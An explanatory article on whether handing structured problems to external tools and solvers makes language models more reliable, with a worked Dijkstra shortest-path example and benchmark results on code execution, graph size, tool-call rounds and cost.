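# Do External Tools and Solvers Make AI Systems More or Less Reliable on Structured Problems?

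## What happens when a language model hands a problem to a solver?

A large language model is a program that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, write this as p(zₙ₊₁ | z₁, …, zₙ), the probability of token zₙ₊₁ given the n tokens before it. Surrounding software picks one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This loop produces all of a chatbot's output, including any arithmetic it writes out.

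A structured problem has exact inputs and exact rules for what counts as a right answer. Examples include finding the quickest route through a road network and drawing up a timetable without clashes. Many such problems have long had solvers, which are programs that answer a precisely stated problem by a fixed algorithm. A language model can attempt the problem by unaided reasoning, working out the answer in text, or it can hand the problem to a solver.

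Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, set the two options side by side for problems about networks, which mathematicians call graphs. Let M be the model, G the graph and Q the question. Unaided reasoning is then M(G, Q) → A, where the model produces the answer A directly. With delegation, the model produces a program C and a computer executes it:

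M(G, Q) → C, exec(C) → A

Without a solver, the model must carry out every step of an algorithm in text, including the repeated loops and backtracking that Hu and colleagues blame for the low accuracy of language-only methods. When the model delegates the problem, a computer carries out those steps, and the model only has to get C right. Whether this makes the whole system more reliable depends on what happens before and after exec(C).

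### Who runs a tool call

A tool is a piece of functionality that a developer has described to the model. To use one, the model makes a tool call, a structured request that names the tool and supplies its inputs. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide to tools for its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model stops after making the request, and other software runs the operation and adds the result, called the payload, to the conversation. The model then continues with the payload as part of its input.

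Usually, the developer's own application runs the tool. For a few tools, including web search and code execution, Anthropic's servers run the tool and usually return the output to the model before the developer sees a response. In both cases, the model can call tools many times before giving a final answer. With a developer's own tool, the model receives a description of the inputs and later the result, but never the tool's code. It therefore can't distinguish a routing program that has a bug from one that doesn't, as long as both return a plausible number of minutes.

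OpenAI's *Function calling*, the equivalent guide for the GPT models, describes the same cycle. Two of its settings matter for reliability. By default, the model's output determines whether a call takes place, but a developer can force a call or rule one out. A developer can also turn on strict mode, which makes the inputs match the declared format. Strict mode can ensure that a travel time is a number, but it can't check that the number is the one the user gave.

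### From question to answer in five stages

Suppose a user describes six one-way roads. A to B takes 4 minutes, A to C takes 2, C to B takes 1, B to D takes 5, C to D takes 8 and D to E takes 3. The user wants the quickest way from A to E.

The model first has to identify the request as a shortest-path problem for which it has a suitable tool. The default setting does not force it to use that tool, and on a network this small it could reasonably try to answer in text.

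The next step is formalisation, which translates a problem stated in ordinary language into the exact input, model or program that a solver needs. Each road becomes an entry with a start, an end and a time, and the entry for a one-way road must record its direction. Hu and colleagues' system does this in two parts. It writes a general statement of the problem without the data, then uses search patterns to extract the data from the user's text. The statement and the patterns can be reused for other problems of the same type.

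Suppose the developer has supplied a tool named shortest_path. With the field names that OpenAI uses, and the inputs unpacked for legibility, the tool call looks like this:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call",
  "call_id": "call_01",
  "name": "shortest_path",
  "arguments": {
    "roads": [["A","B",4], ["A","C",2], ["C","B",1],
              ["B","D",5], ["C","D",8], ["D","E",3]],
    "start": "A",
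    "goal": "E"
  }
}
```

Execution follows: a computer carries out the steps of the algorithm. The standard choice here is Dijkstra's algorithm, which the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. It keeps, for every junction v, the shortest time d(v) that it has found so far from the start. At the outset d(A) is 0 and every other value is infinite. The algorithm then repeats one step. It takes the unsettled junction u with the smallest d(u), settles it by fixing that value for good, and examines each road leading out of u. If w(u,v) is the time along the road from u to v, and

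d(u) + w(u,v) < d(v),

then the sum replaces d(v), and the algorithm notes that the best way into v now comes from u. On the six roads the run goes as follows.

| Junction settled | Best time to B | Best time to C | Best time to D | Best time to E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0 | 4, from A | 2, from A | none yet | none yet |
| C at 2 | 3, from C | 2, final | 10, from C | none yet |
| B at 3 | 3, final | 2, final | 8, from B | none yet |
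| D at 8 | 3, final | 2, final | 8, final | 11, from D |
| E at 11 | 3, final | 2, final | 8, final | 11, final |

The algorithm revises two entries as it runs. B's time drops from 4 by the direct road to 3 by the detour through C. D's time drops from 10 to 8 once the algorithm settles B and finds a route through it. Reading the notes backwards from E gives D, B, C and A, so the quickest route is A-C-B-D-E, at 2 + 1 + 5 + 3 = 11 minutes. The only other routes are A-B-D-E, at 12 minutes, and A-C-D-E, at 13. A reply that gave the 12-minute route would look reasonable to anyone who did not redo the sum.

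Settling a junction for good is safe because any other way of reaching it would have to pass through a junction whose recorded time is already at least as large, and the rest of that trip could not take less than no time. (The argument needs every road time to be zero or more.)

The tool then returns its payload, tied to the request by the same identifier:

```json
{
  "type": "function_call_output",
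  "call_id": "call_01",
  "output": {"route": ["A","C","B","D","E"], "minutes": 11}
}
```

The developer chooses the payload's contents and format. This one leaves out the intermediate distances, so the model has no record of how the algorithm reached 11. Payloads can also lose precision. The calculator that Schick and colleagues attached to their model rounded every result to two decimal places, so 400 divided by 1,400 came back as 0.29.

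Finally, the model reports the answer, perhaps that the trip takes 11 minutes by way of C, B and D. It again generates its reply by next-token prediction, from a conversation that now includes the payload. The payload makes the right reply far more probable, but the call-and-return mechanism does not check the reply against the payload.

### Three forms of delegation

Researchers developed the main forms of delegation within about six months. In November 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL*, had a model write its reasoning as a Python program and left the calculation to a Python interpreter. In February 2023, Schick and colleagues trained a model to place calls to five tools, including a calculator and a calendar, in its own text. To build the training data, they had a model propose calls, ran them, and kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict.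 When the trained model produced the marker that precedes a result, software paused the text, ran the tool and inserted the output before the model continued. In May 2023, Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had models translate logic puzzles into formal languages and passed the translations to existing solvers.

The shortest_path function called above is ready-made, like Schick and colleagues' calculator. Someone else wrote the algorithm, and the model supplies only the inputs. That leaves little for the model to get wrong, but the function can answer only the kind of question its developer foresaw. For example, shortest_path has no input for a user's added condition that the trip must avoid B after five o'clock.

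Writing and running a program is more flexible. In one of Gao and colleagues' examples, Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores the three numbers under meaningful names, multiplies bagels by price and subtracts the result from the starting amount, and the interpreter returns 8. For the road problem, a program could store the six roads and call a shortest-path routine from NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, or it could implement Dijkstra's algorithm line by line. Hu and colleagues argue that systems that rely on library routines struggle with problems that no routine covers, so their own method has a model design an algorithm first and then turn it into code. With this added freedom, the model can make mistakes in the procedure as well as in the data.

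The remaining option is a declarative model. Here the language model states what must be true of an answer, and the solver works out how to find one. For the roads, let each variable below equal 1 if the route uses that road and 0 if it does not:

```
minimise    4·AB + 2·AC + 1·CB + 5·BD + 8·CD + 3·DE
subject to  AB + AC = 1
            AB + CB = BD
            AC = CB + CD
            BD + CD = DE
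            DE = 1
```

The first constraint makes the route leave A by exactly one road, and the last makes it arrive at E. The three constraints in between make the route leave each middle junction as often as it enters. An optimisation solver sets AC, CB, BD and DE to 1 and the other two variables to 0, for a total of 11. The model contains no instructions for settling junctions or for any other search method.

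Pan and colleagues chose the declarative form because logic puzzles often call for supposition, case-by-case analysis and elimination, which are awkward to write as a series of commands. In their system, the sentence "The blue book is to the right of the yellow book" becomes blue_book > yellow_book, with each book's position a whole number from 1 to 5. They connected four solvers, including Microsoft's theorem prover Z3, each suited to a different kind of puzzle. A separate component, either a fixed rule or a language model, reports the solver's result in words. For example, it turns convertible 1, tractor 2, minivan 3 into the statement that the convertible is the oldest.

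Ready-made functions are now ordinary products. Google's *Maps Experience agent tools* service, for example, gives language models access to places, weather and routes. Applications can reach it through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that servers use to offer tools to language models. One of the tools, compute_routes, takes an origin, a destination and up to 25 stops between them, and returns the distance and duration of each route.

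The tool's description in Google's *MCP Reference* consists mostly of instructions to the model, several of which cover what to do before and after the tool runs. For a question like "How far is A from B?", the model must enter B as the origin and A as the destination, which can change the answer where roads are one-way. If the user has left out the origin or the destination, the model must ask for it before calling the tool. If the list of routes comes back empty, the model must tell the user so and "not guess a route." However, a model can fail to follow these written instructions.

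### What a solver guarantees

Dijkstra's algorithm provably finds the shortest travel times in any network with no negative road times. A correct implementation therefore never returns 12 minutes for the network in the example.

The proof applies only to the problem as entered. If the one-minute road from C to B is left out, the same program returns 12 minutes, which is the correct answer for the network it received. Pan and colleagues say their own system's reasoning is faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". Google's tool has a similar limitation because its default setting ignores live traffic, incidents and closures. A user who asks for the quickest way across town may get the best route through a road network that still includes a closed bridge.

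The strength of the guarantee also depends on how the language model delegates the problem. If it calls a ready-made function, each call runs a proven algorithm, provided the developer implemented it properly. If it writes a declarative model, the solver's guarantee applies to whatever constraints the language model wrote down. If it writes a Python program, the guarantee is much weaker because the interpreter simply runs the program as written. If that program contains a faulty version of Dijkstra's loop, the proof of the algorithm no longer applies.

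### Four meanings of reliability

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, lists reliability as one attribute of a dependable system, alongside availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. For a language model with a solver, reliability itself covers four separate properties, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

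Accuracy, the most familiar measure, is the share of all problems answered correctly. Fidelity is the share of *returned* answers that are correct. If a solver returns answers for a fraction r of the problems, and a fraction f of those answers is correct, the solver alone contributes r × f to accuracy.

How often a formalisation runs and how often its answer is right can differ widely, as Pan and colleagues found when they gave GPT-4 analytical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test. Only 32.6% of its formalisations ran, and 60.0% of those led to the right answer, so the solver answered about 20% of the questions correctly. That is poor for a user who wants every question answered, but someone who sees only the returned answers would judge the system by the 60%. Pan and colleagues then let GPT-4 use the solver's error messages to revise its failed formalisations.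 The share that ran rose to 39.8%, while the share of those that led to the right answer fell to 58.8%. That drop is too small to mean much on about 90 questions, but returning more answers clearly did not make them more accurate.

An ordinary solver gives the same output for the same input, but a language model may not, because the software around it often draws the next token at random from the distribution. Two runs can then produce different formalisations of the same problem. Gao and colleagues used this variation to improve accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A single program per problem, built from the most probable tokens, solved 72.0% of them, while taking the most common answer from 40 sampled programs solved 80.4%. Voting could hardly have produced this gain unless some of the samples disagreed. Agreement alone proves little, however, since a system can return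 the same wrong answer on every run.

Finally, failures differ in whether the system reports them. A signalled failure is one that the system reports, such as an error message, a timeout or an empty list of routes. A silent failure is a wrong or unusable result that looks like a success. Pan and colleagues' system produces both. If a formalisation contains a grammatical mistake, the solver stops with an error, but if it is grammatical and describes the wrong problem, the solver returns an answer. The difference matters a lot to users, because they know to try again after a signalled failure but may trust the result of a silent one.

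A failure signal also has to reach someone. In Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the payload can carry an error flag, so the model sees the failure when it writes its reply. In Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, the model reads tool errors and can recover from them, but protocol errors go to the surrounding software and the model never sees them. The software or the model may also receive a signal and not pass it on. When a formalisation would not run, Pan and colleagues' system answered using unaided reasoning instead, which brought its accuracy on the law school questions to 43.04%. The solver had signalled a failure on about two thirds of those questions, and the system still answered all of them.

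## How much accuracy does a solver add, and where does the gain come from?

When a model delegates a problem, it writes code instead of prose, and a computer carries out the steps instead of the model. Either change could raise the score. Writing a program might make the model spell out its procedure more exactly, which could help even if nobody ran the program.

Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, separated the effect of writing code from the effect of running it by giving each problem to a model in three ways. In the first, the model reasoned in words and was forbidden to use code. In the second, it wrote a Python program and then worked out in text what the program would return. In the third, a Python interpreter ran that same program.

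| Condition | Form of the reasoning | What carries out the steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Ordinary language | The model | 17.21% |
| Simulated code | A Python program | The model | 17.37% |
| Executed code | The same Python program | A Python interpreter | 48.84% |

The 40 tasks cover arithmetic, sorting, string matching, geometry, graphs and hard optimisation problems such as finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Six models attempted 1,113 problems three times each, which gives 20,034 comparisons between the conditions.

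Writing code made no measurable difference by itself. Models that wrote code and simulated running it scored 0.15 percentage points higher than when they reasoned in words (95% confidence interval −0.30 to +0.61). Actually running the code added another 31.47 points (29.20 to 33.71). All six models followed this pattern, scoring 12.7% to 23.3% in words and 42.1% to 52.7% with executed code. This supports Hu and colleagues' explanation for the low accuracy of language-only methods.

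### How often a model misruns its own program

Tong and colleagues break the gain down with a short formula. Let C be the event that the program, when a computer runs it, gives the right answer. Executed code then fails exactly when C does not happen:

risk of executing = Pr(not C)

Simulated code can fail in two ways. If the program is correct, the model may still make a mistake while stepping through it. Call the probability of that e_C. If the program is wrong or crashes, the model will usually be wrong too, but it may reach the right answer anyway with some probability r. Adding the two cases gives:

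risk of simulating = Pr(C)·e_C + Pr(not C)·(1 − r)

Subtracting the risk of executing leaves the advantage of running the code:

Pr(C)·e_C − Pr(not C)·r

The left-hand term counts correct programs that the model ran incorrectly, which made up 33.08% of all attempts in the experiment. The right-hand term counts bad programs from which the model still got the right answer, and these made up 1.61%. The difference is the 31.47 points above.

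Programs gave the right answer in 48.84% of attempts. When a model had written a correct program, it still got the wrong answer from simulating it about 68% of the time (33.08 / 48.84). On the road network from A to E, for example, a model might write Dijkstra's algorithm correctly but lose track of one distance while stepping through it and report 12 minutes instead of 11.

When the program failed, the model still reached the right answer only about 3% of the time (1.61 / 51.16). This is an upper bound on how often it worked around a bug, because it may have ignored the program and answered directly from the question.

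Executed code still failed on about half of the attempts. About 70% of the failed runs returned a wrong answer without raising an error, and the rest had a syntax error, crashed or ran out of time.

The gain varied a lot by problem type. On six tasks that Tong and colleagues class as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, accuracy rose from 16.8% with simulated code to 69.7% with executed code. The interpreter could load PuLP, a Python library that passes optimisation problems to a solver. A program that calls such a library takes only a few lines to write, but to simulate it in text, the model must carry out the solver's whole search itself. Some of the gain on these tasks may therefore come from existing solvers and not just from running the model's own steps correctly.

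By contrast, ten tasks scored 0% in all three conditions. They include sorting, which Python does with a single command, so the zeros more likely reflect how the test presented or scored the answers than how hard the tasks are. These tasks make up 106 of the 1,113 problems, and leaving them out would raise the advantage of execution to about 35 points.

The gap also widened as problems grew, for instance when numbers had more digits or tables had more rows, as expected if a model's small errors accumulate over many steps.

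### Why code alone added nothing

It may seem odd that writing a program did not help at all until a computer ran it. Tong and colleagues explain this with a simplified mathematical model. Suppose that a piece of reasoning consists of a core B, which determines the answer, and surface detail U, such as variable names or choice of words. Code and prose share the same core, but prose has extra surface detail η:

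U_prose = U_code + η

Now take any linear predictor that reads the core and the surface detail, and let v be the weights that it puts on the surface detail. If the surface detail averages out to zero and carries no information about the answer, the predictor's expected squared error on code minus its error on prose is:

−vᵀ E[ηηᵀ] v ≤ 0

Code can't do worse than prose here, because the extra wording in prose only adds noise. But it also doesn't do much better, since any predictor that ignores the extra wording does equally well on both. This follows fairly directly from assuming that the extra wording never carries useful information, and language models are not linear predictors, so the argument is more an intuition than a proof.

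Tong and colleagues also tested the idea by having models translate programs back into prose, then giving a model the problem with either the translated reasoning or its original prose reasoning. In the main test, on 1,000 problems per model, the two kinds of prose led to similar accuracy. In a follow-up, however, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39.0% on the problem alone, 56.5% with the original prose and 52.0% with the translation. When the translator received no worked examples, the translation fell 13 points behind. Some useful information was lost between the code and the prose, though the cause could be the translation rather than the code.

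### Stronger models gain less

The six models in the main experiment were Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mixtral 8x22B and Codestral. None is a frontier model, and a model that scores 17% in words has a lot of room to improve.

Tong and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 problems on two stronger models. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in words, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code. The last figure covers only 324 responses, apparently because Tong and colleagues left out those they could not parse. If the missing 26 count as failures, executed code scores 50.0%. Running the code therefore adds about 9 to 13 points over simulating it, compared with 31 in the main experiment.

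The results for Claude Opus 4.6 can't show how much it gained from execution, or whether it gained at all, because so many responses are missing. Its scores were 52.7%, 73.4% and 77.5%, but they cover 330, 158 and 138 responses respectively. If every missing response counted as a failure, words would beat executed code by 174 correct answers to 107.

*MathConstraint* (Pati, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of strong models, with 329 problems of 39 types in its main set. For each problem, the model must find an arrangement that satisfies every constraint or state that none exists. One problem is to place ten marks on a 10 by 10 grid, one in each row and column, so that no two pairs of marks are the same distance and direction apart. A single repeat among the 45 pairs makes the whole answer wrong.

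Pati and colleagues used a solver to check in advance whether each problem had a solution. To grade an arrangement, they added it to the original constraints and ran the solver again, so any valid arrangement counted, not just the one their solver had found. Twelve models attempted every problem twice, once without tools and once with an isolated Python environment. It included Z3 and several SAT solvers, which check whether some assignment of true and false values to variables satisfies a logical formula.

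| Model | Without tools | With tools | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9% | 80.9% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6% | 77.5% | +34.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7% | 72.9% | +21.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.5% | 70.5% | +52.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1% | 66.6% | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 47.4% | 66.3% | +18.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.9% | 62.3% | +37.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 35.9% | 59.9% | +24.0 |
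| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5% | 41.3% | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.0% | 36.5% | +2.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5% | 36.5% | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.5% | 31.9% | +23.4 |

Pati and colleagues report a mean gain of 28 points, which matches the mean for the six models they class as frontier, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The mean gain over all twelve models is about 20 points.

These gains are also larger than a user should expect on ordinary problems. Pati and colleagues kept a problem only if at least one of the six frontier models failed on it, which lowers the unaided scores. They also released an easier set of 266 problems, where tools raised GPT-5.5's score from 87.6% to 91.7% and Sonnet 4.6's from 75.2% to 89.8%. Tools can add little when a model already solves most of the problems in text.

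### Three sources of the gain on hard problems

Without tools, models were much better at saying whether a solution exists than at producing one. Sonnet 4.6 gave the right yes-or-no answer on 72.0% of the problems, but only 18.5% of its complete answers passed the check. Pati and colleagues call this difference the witness gap, because a witness in mathematics is an object that proves a claim of existence. A model can guess that a grid of marks exists, perhaps because it has seen similar puzzles, but it can't guess the positions of all ten marks. Pati and colleagues read the recorded runs and found that models often said a solution existed and then submitted an invalid one, or failed to find one and wrongly concluded that none existed.

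Tools helped a lot here because a program can search through candidates and check each one. With tools, Sonnet 4.6 submitted 70 invalid arrangements, down from 175, and its witness gap shrank from 53.5 points to 21.3. Part of this improvement reflects the setup, since Pati and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 without extended thinking, an option that lets a model write out long reasoning before it answers. They conclude that tool calls can partly replace such reasoning, so Sonnet's 52-point gain is relative to a model that had little room to reason.

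GPT-5.5 gained for a different reason. It submitted about as many invalid arrangements with tools (44) as without them (40), and its witness gap stayed at roughly 13 points, but it finished more often. Each response was limited to 16,384 tokens, and the number of runs that failed because of their length fell by 45 with tools, from 55 to 10. Its correct answers rose by 46. Claude Opus 4.7 shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Its failures from length fell from 128 to 4, and its correct answers rose by 115.

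The match between these totals suggests, but does not prove, that the problems tools solved were the ones left unfinished without them. A few lines of code can replace many thousands of tokens of written search. A higher length limit might therefore have raised the unaided scores and reduced the gain.

The gain also depended on the type of problem. On 22 problems, the models had to say whether a network contains a group of a given size in which no two members are connected. In 21 of them, no such group exists, so answering "no" was enough. Opus 4.7 solved 5% of the 22 problems without tools and 100% with them. The other five frontier models also reached 100% with tools. An exhaustive search gives a definite answer to this kind of question, while a written argument easily misses a case.

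Much of the code that the models ran did not use a solver in the strict sense. Sonnet 4.6 used plain brute-force loops in 60% of its code runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 47%. Grok 4.20 used Z3 in 44% of its runs, an unusually high share. The scores therefore measure the value of being able to run code with solvers available, and can't show how much the solvers themselves added.

### Most successful runs needed several attempts

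Pati and colleagues allowed each model up to eight rounds of tool calls per problem, where a round is one exchange of requests and results. To estimate what a smaller allowance would do, they went back to the recorded runs and counted only the successes that had come within k rounds:

SIM@k = (1/N) Σ vᵢ · 1{rᵢ ≤ k}

Here N is the number of problems, vᵢ is 1 if the answer to problem i passed the check and 0 otherwise, and rᵢ is the number of rounds the model used. The last factor is 1 if the model used at most k rounds and 0 otherwise.

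| Model | 8 rounds | 4 rounds | 2 rounds | 1 round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 33.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.5% | 59.3% | 30.4% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.9% | 63.2% | 41.0% | 19.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 1.5% |

Cutting the limit from eight rounds to four lowered Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by about 37 points, the largest drop of any model. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy didn't fall, because it had either succeeded or stopped by the second round. The other models mostly used the extra rounds to write a program, find what went wrong and try again. A system that permits only one or two calls may therefore get very little of the published gain.

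The figures for smaller allowances are lower bounds because the instructions never mentioned a limit on rounds. If they had stated a limit of four, a model might have skipped some exploration and done better than its replayed score.

How a test scores unfinished runs can matter just as much. GPT-5.5 ended 88 of its runs without formally submitting an answer. Pati and colleagues' software extracted answers from the final text of these runs, and 67 were right. If all 88 had counted as failures, GPT-5.5 would have scored 60.5% with tools, below the 66.9% it scored without them. In an application that accepts only formally submitted answers, tools could therefore lower GPT-5.5's accuracy instead of raising it.

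### When tools lowered the score

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fell from 39.5% without tools to 36.5% with them on the main set. A breakdown by type of answer suggests that the score without tools overstates the model's ability. About 31% of the problems have no solution, so a model that always answered "no solution" would score about 31%. Without tools, GPT-OSS-120B came close to doing that. It was right on 95% of the problems that have no solution, but only 15% of the rest.

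With tools, the model solved slightly more of the problems that have a solution (21%), but its accuracy on problems without one dropped to 71%, which outweighed the gain. It answered "no" less often, and so lost points that it had probably not earned by reasoning. Chance could also explain much of the small overall change of 3 points, since each model attempted each problem only once per condition.

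DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a larger drop with tools, from 82.7% to 71.8% on the easier set. The whole loss came from problems that ask for a graph with given properties. The model solved 95% of these without tools and 77% with them, while its score on the remaining problems stayed at 65%.

Pati and colleagues' counts suggest that the problem was runs that never reached a proper answer. With tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro submitted an answer on only about 60% of the easier problems, compared to 97% for Opus 4.7. On the main set, it used up all its rounds in 57 runs, and in another 27 the software could not parse what it returned. It had also failed to finish many of those harder problems without tools, mostly because of length, so the failures with and without tools roughly offset each other. On the easier set, it had little trouble finishing without tools, so adding them caused new failures and prevented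 few existing ones. This explanation fits the counts, but it is an inference.

In one recorded run, the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash found a correct answer but submitted it in the wrong format. The task was to order 0 and 1, with some values fixed in advance. The model wrote a short program, confirmed that 0, 1 was correct and submitted it as a plain list. The checker rejected the answer because each value had to be labeled with the name of its variable.

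### What happens as the graph grows

The problems in *MathConstraint* are hard but short to state. Many practical problems need only a standard algorithm but involve long data. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) tests this case with GraphGym, a set of 202 tasks on graphs of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 nodes. Nodes are the points of a network, like the junctions in the road example. A graph of 10 nodes takes up about 200 tokens, and one of 10,000 nodes takes up about 117,000.

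Wang and colleagues tested 15 models in three conditions: reasoning in text about a graph in the prompt, writing a program with the graph in the prompt, and writing a program that would read the graph from a file. The table shows the share of answers that were completely correct, averaged over six model families.

| Nodes | Text | Code, graph in the prompt | Code, graph in a file |
|---|---|---|---|
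| 10 | 66.7% | 77.9% | 77.7% |
| 100 | 38.8% | 52.3% | 74.3% |
| 1,000 | 19.8% | 23.1% | 71.4% |
| 10,000 | 10.4% | 14.2% | 46.3% |

On the smallest graphs, code was only about 11 points more accurate than text. At 1,000 nodes, code that read from a file was 52 points ahead. Accuracy in text could fall nearly to zero for individual models, as when Qwen2.5-72B dropped from 31.7% at 10 nodes to 0.5% at 10,000. The accuracy of code that read from a file also dropped at 10,000 nodes, but Wang and colleagues attribute that mainly to programs running out of time or memory, failures that a system can report.

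Most of the advantage disappeared when the graph was in the prompt. A very long prompt seems to make the model worse at writing the program, even though a program to find a shortest path is the same for 10 nodes as for 10,000. The model's errors in copying the graph don't affect the scores in the middle column, because Wang and colleagues ran each program on their own copy of the data.

Accuracy was much lower when models had to copy the graph as well as write the program. They extracted the graph correctly only 54.5% of the time, and average accuracy across individual models fell from 39.0% to 24.5% when both the program and the copied graph had to be right. This was slightly worse than answering in words, which averaged about 29% when model families are weighted by their number of models.

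In the road example, then, a shortest_path tool is most useful when it can load the road network itself. If the model has to write out every road as input, it may copy some wrongly.

Even without the copying requirement, one model, Google's Gemma, scored lower with code (36.0%) than in text (47.4%) when the graph was in the prompt. With the graph in a file, it scored 74.3%.

### Combined tasks and disguised ones

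GraphGym also combines up to four basic tasks into one problem. For example, a combined problem might be to find the quickest route on which every junction has at least three roads. Going from one task to four lowered accuracy in every condition.

| Condition | One task | Four tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 39.6% | 25.1% | 14.5 |
| Code, graph in the prompt | 48.9% | 31.9% | 17.0 |
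| Code, graph in a file | 74.1% | 52.9% | 21.2 |

Code lost more points than text, but it also started higher. Text lost about 37% of its starting score, and code with a file lost about 29%. Code still lost accuracy because the model has to work out how the steps fit together, even though a computer carries out four steps as reliably as one.

Describing the problem as a story lowered accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues tested two versions of each task, one in the language of graph theory and one as a practical situation that never mentions a graph. Accuracy on the practical version was 3.5 points lower when models wrote code with the graph in a file, 2.2 points lower when they wrote code with the graph in the prompt, and 1.7 points lower when they answered in text. At least on these tasks, models usually recognised the underlying problem. However, a language model wrote the stories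 and another screened them for clarity, so real users' descriptions may be much messier.

The kind of task mattered more. GraphGym includes 40 classical graph problems, such as finding shortest paths, and 60 problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. On graphs of 10 nodes, strong models that wrote code solved 97.8% of the classical problems but only 72.5% to 85.0% of the LeetCode problems. Python libraries such as NetworkX already contain routines for many of the classical problems, so the model often only has to choose the right one. This fits Hu and colleagues' argument that systems struggle when no library routine covers the problem. It also means that a test with only classical problems will overstate how well delegation works in general.

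Giving models more information about the library did not solve this. Wang and colleagues automatically selected descriptions of NetworkX routines to match each question and added them to the prompt. This improved code's accuracy mainly on classical problems stated in graph terms, but lowered it on average. They suggest that the descriptions sometimes led models to use the wrong routine.

Special training did not help much either. GCoder, which other researchers had trained to solve graph problems with code, did worse than the general model it came from at every graph size. Wang and colleagues also trained graph neural networks separately for each of 70 tasks with simple numerical or yes-or-no answers. These networks, which process a graph directly instead of reading it as text, averaged 45.5%, compared with 39.3% for language models that reasoned in text and 61.1% for language models that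 wrote code.

GraphGym mostly tests open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, along with OpenAI's o4-mini. Newer models may handle long prompts better, which would raise the scores for text and for code with the graph in the prompt. Programs that read the graph from a file should benefit less, because most of the graph never passes through the model.

Wang and colleagues had a language model write the reference solutions for their test, then checked them against test cases that people had prepared. About 80% of the programs were correct, which gives a sense of how far generated programs can be trusted. The rest needed revision before anyone could use them to grade other models.

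## When is a tool call worth its cost, and do models choose well?

Running the solver is usually the fastest part of a tool call. On a network with V junctions and E roads, Dijkstra's algorithm takes on the order of (V + E) log V steps if it uses a heap, a data structure that finds the smallest remaining value quickly. For 10,000 junctions and 20,000 roads, this is about 30,000 × 13.3, or 400,000 steps, which an ordinary computer finishes in well under a second.

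A model working in text has to write the steps out. Even if it skips the heap's bookkeeping and writes only ten tokens for each junction and each road, it needs 300,000 tokens, which take 50 minutes at 100 tokens per second.

The answer would probably also be wrong, since the GraphGym tests showed that accuracy falls steeply as networks grow when models work in text. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine kinds of problem, using networks of 8 to 160 nodes sampled from real ones such as city streets and airline routes. Most models scored below 50% once a network had more than 120 nodes. The models also wrote a lot of text to check their own work, but most of this checking did not make the answers more accurate.

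### What else a tool call costs

Every step before and after the solver runs adds tokens or delay. A program also needs an isolated environment, called a sandbox, which takes time to start, and each error message can lead to another attempt.

*Probing Scientific General Intelligence of LLMs with Scientist-Aligned Workflows* (2025) reports that the average time models spent on a Python tool ranged from 5.48 seconds for GPT-4o to 52.94 seconds for DeepSeek-R1. These times include debugging and rerunning the code. GPT-4o mostly ran its code once, while DeepSeek-R1 went through more rounds of correction, so the tenfold difference has little to do with the speed of Python.

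Much of the delay can also come from text the model writes around the calls. In *FinRetrieval* (2026), a test in which models look up financial figures with tools, OpenAI's model took a median of 9.9 seconds per question with reasoning off and 31.2 seconds with it on. With reasoning on, every model tested took between 25 and 45 seconds.

Long reasoning also uses many tokens. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) found that reasoning modes multiplied output tokens by 10 to 14 and running time by 4 to 6. For the small model Qwen3 4B, accuracy rose from 37.8% to 50.5%, but the average conversation grew from 900 tokens to about 12,600. A larger model from the same family reached 49.1% without the reasoning mode, using 630 tokens. Switching to a larger model can therefore be cheaper than generating more text, although each of its tokens costs more.

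Tools don't always make a task slower, however. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) compared software tasks done by a model on its own, by a single agent and by more complex arrangements of agents. Energy use and delay generally rose with complexity, and the multi-agent arrangement never used the least energy. But for code generation and log analysis, a single agent was sometimes faster than the model on its own.

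A call to a local calculator costs no money, while a web search usually has a price. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let GPT-5.5 decide when to search while it answered 500 questions about people, products and other named things. The searches cost $0.94 in one set-up and $5.80 in another, or roughly 0.2 and 1.2 cents per question. They were cheap, but GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 out of 1 both with and without them.

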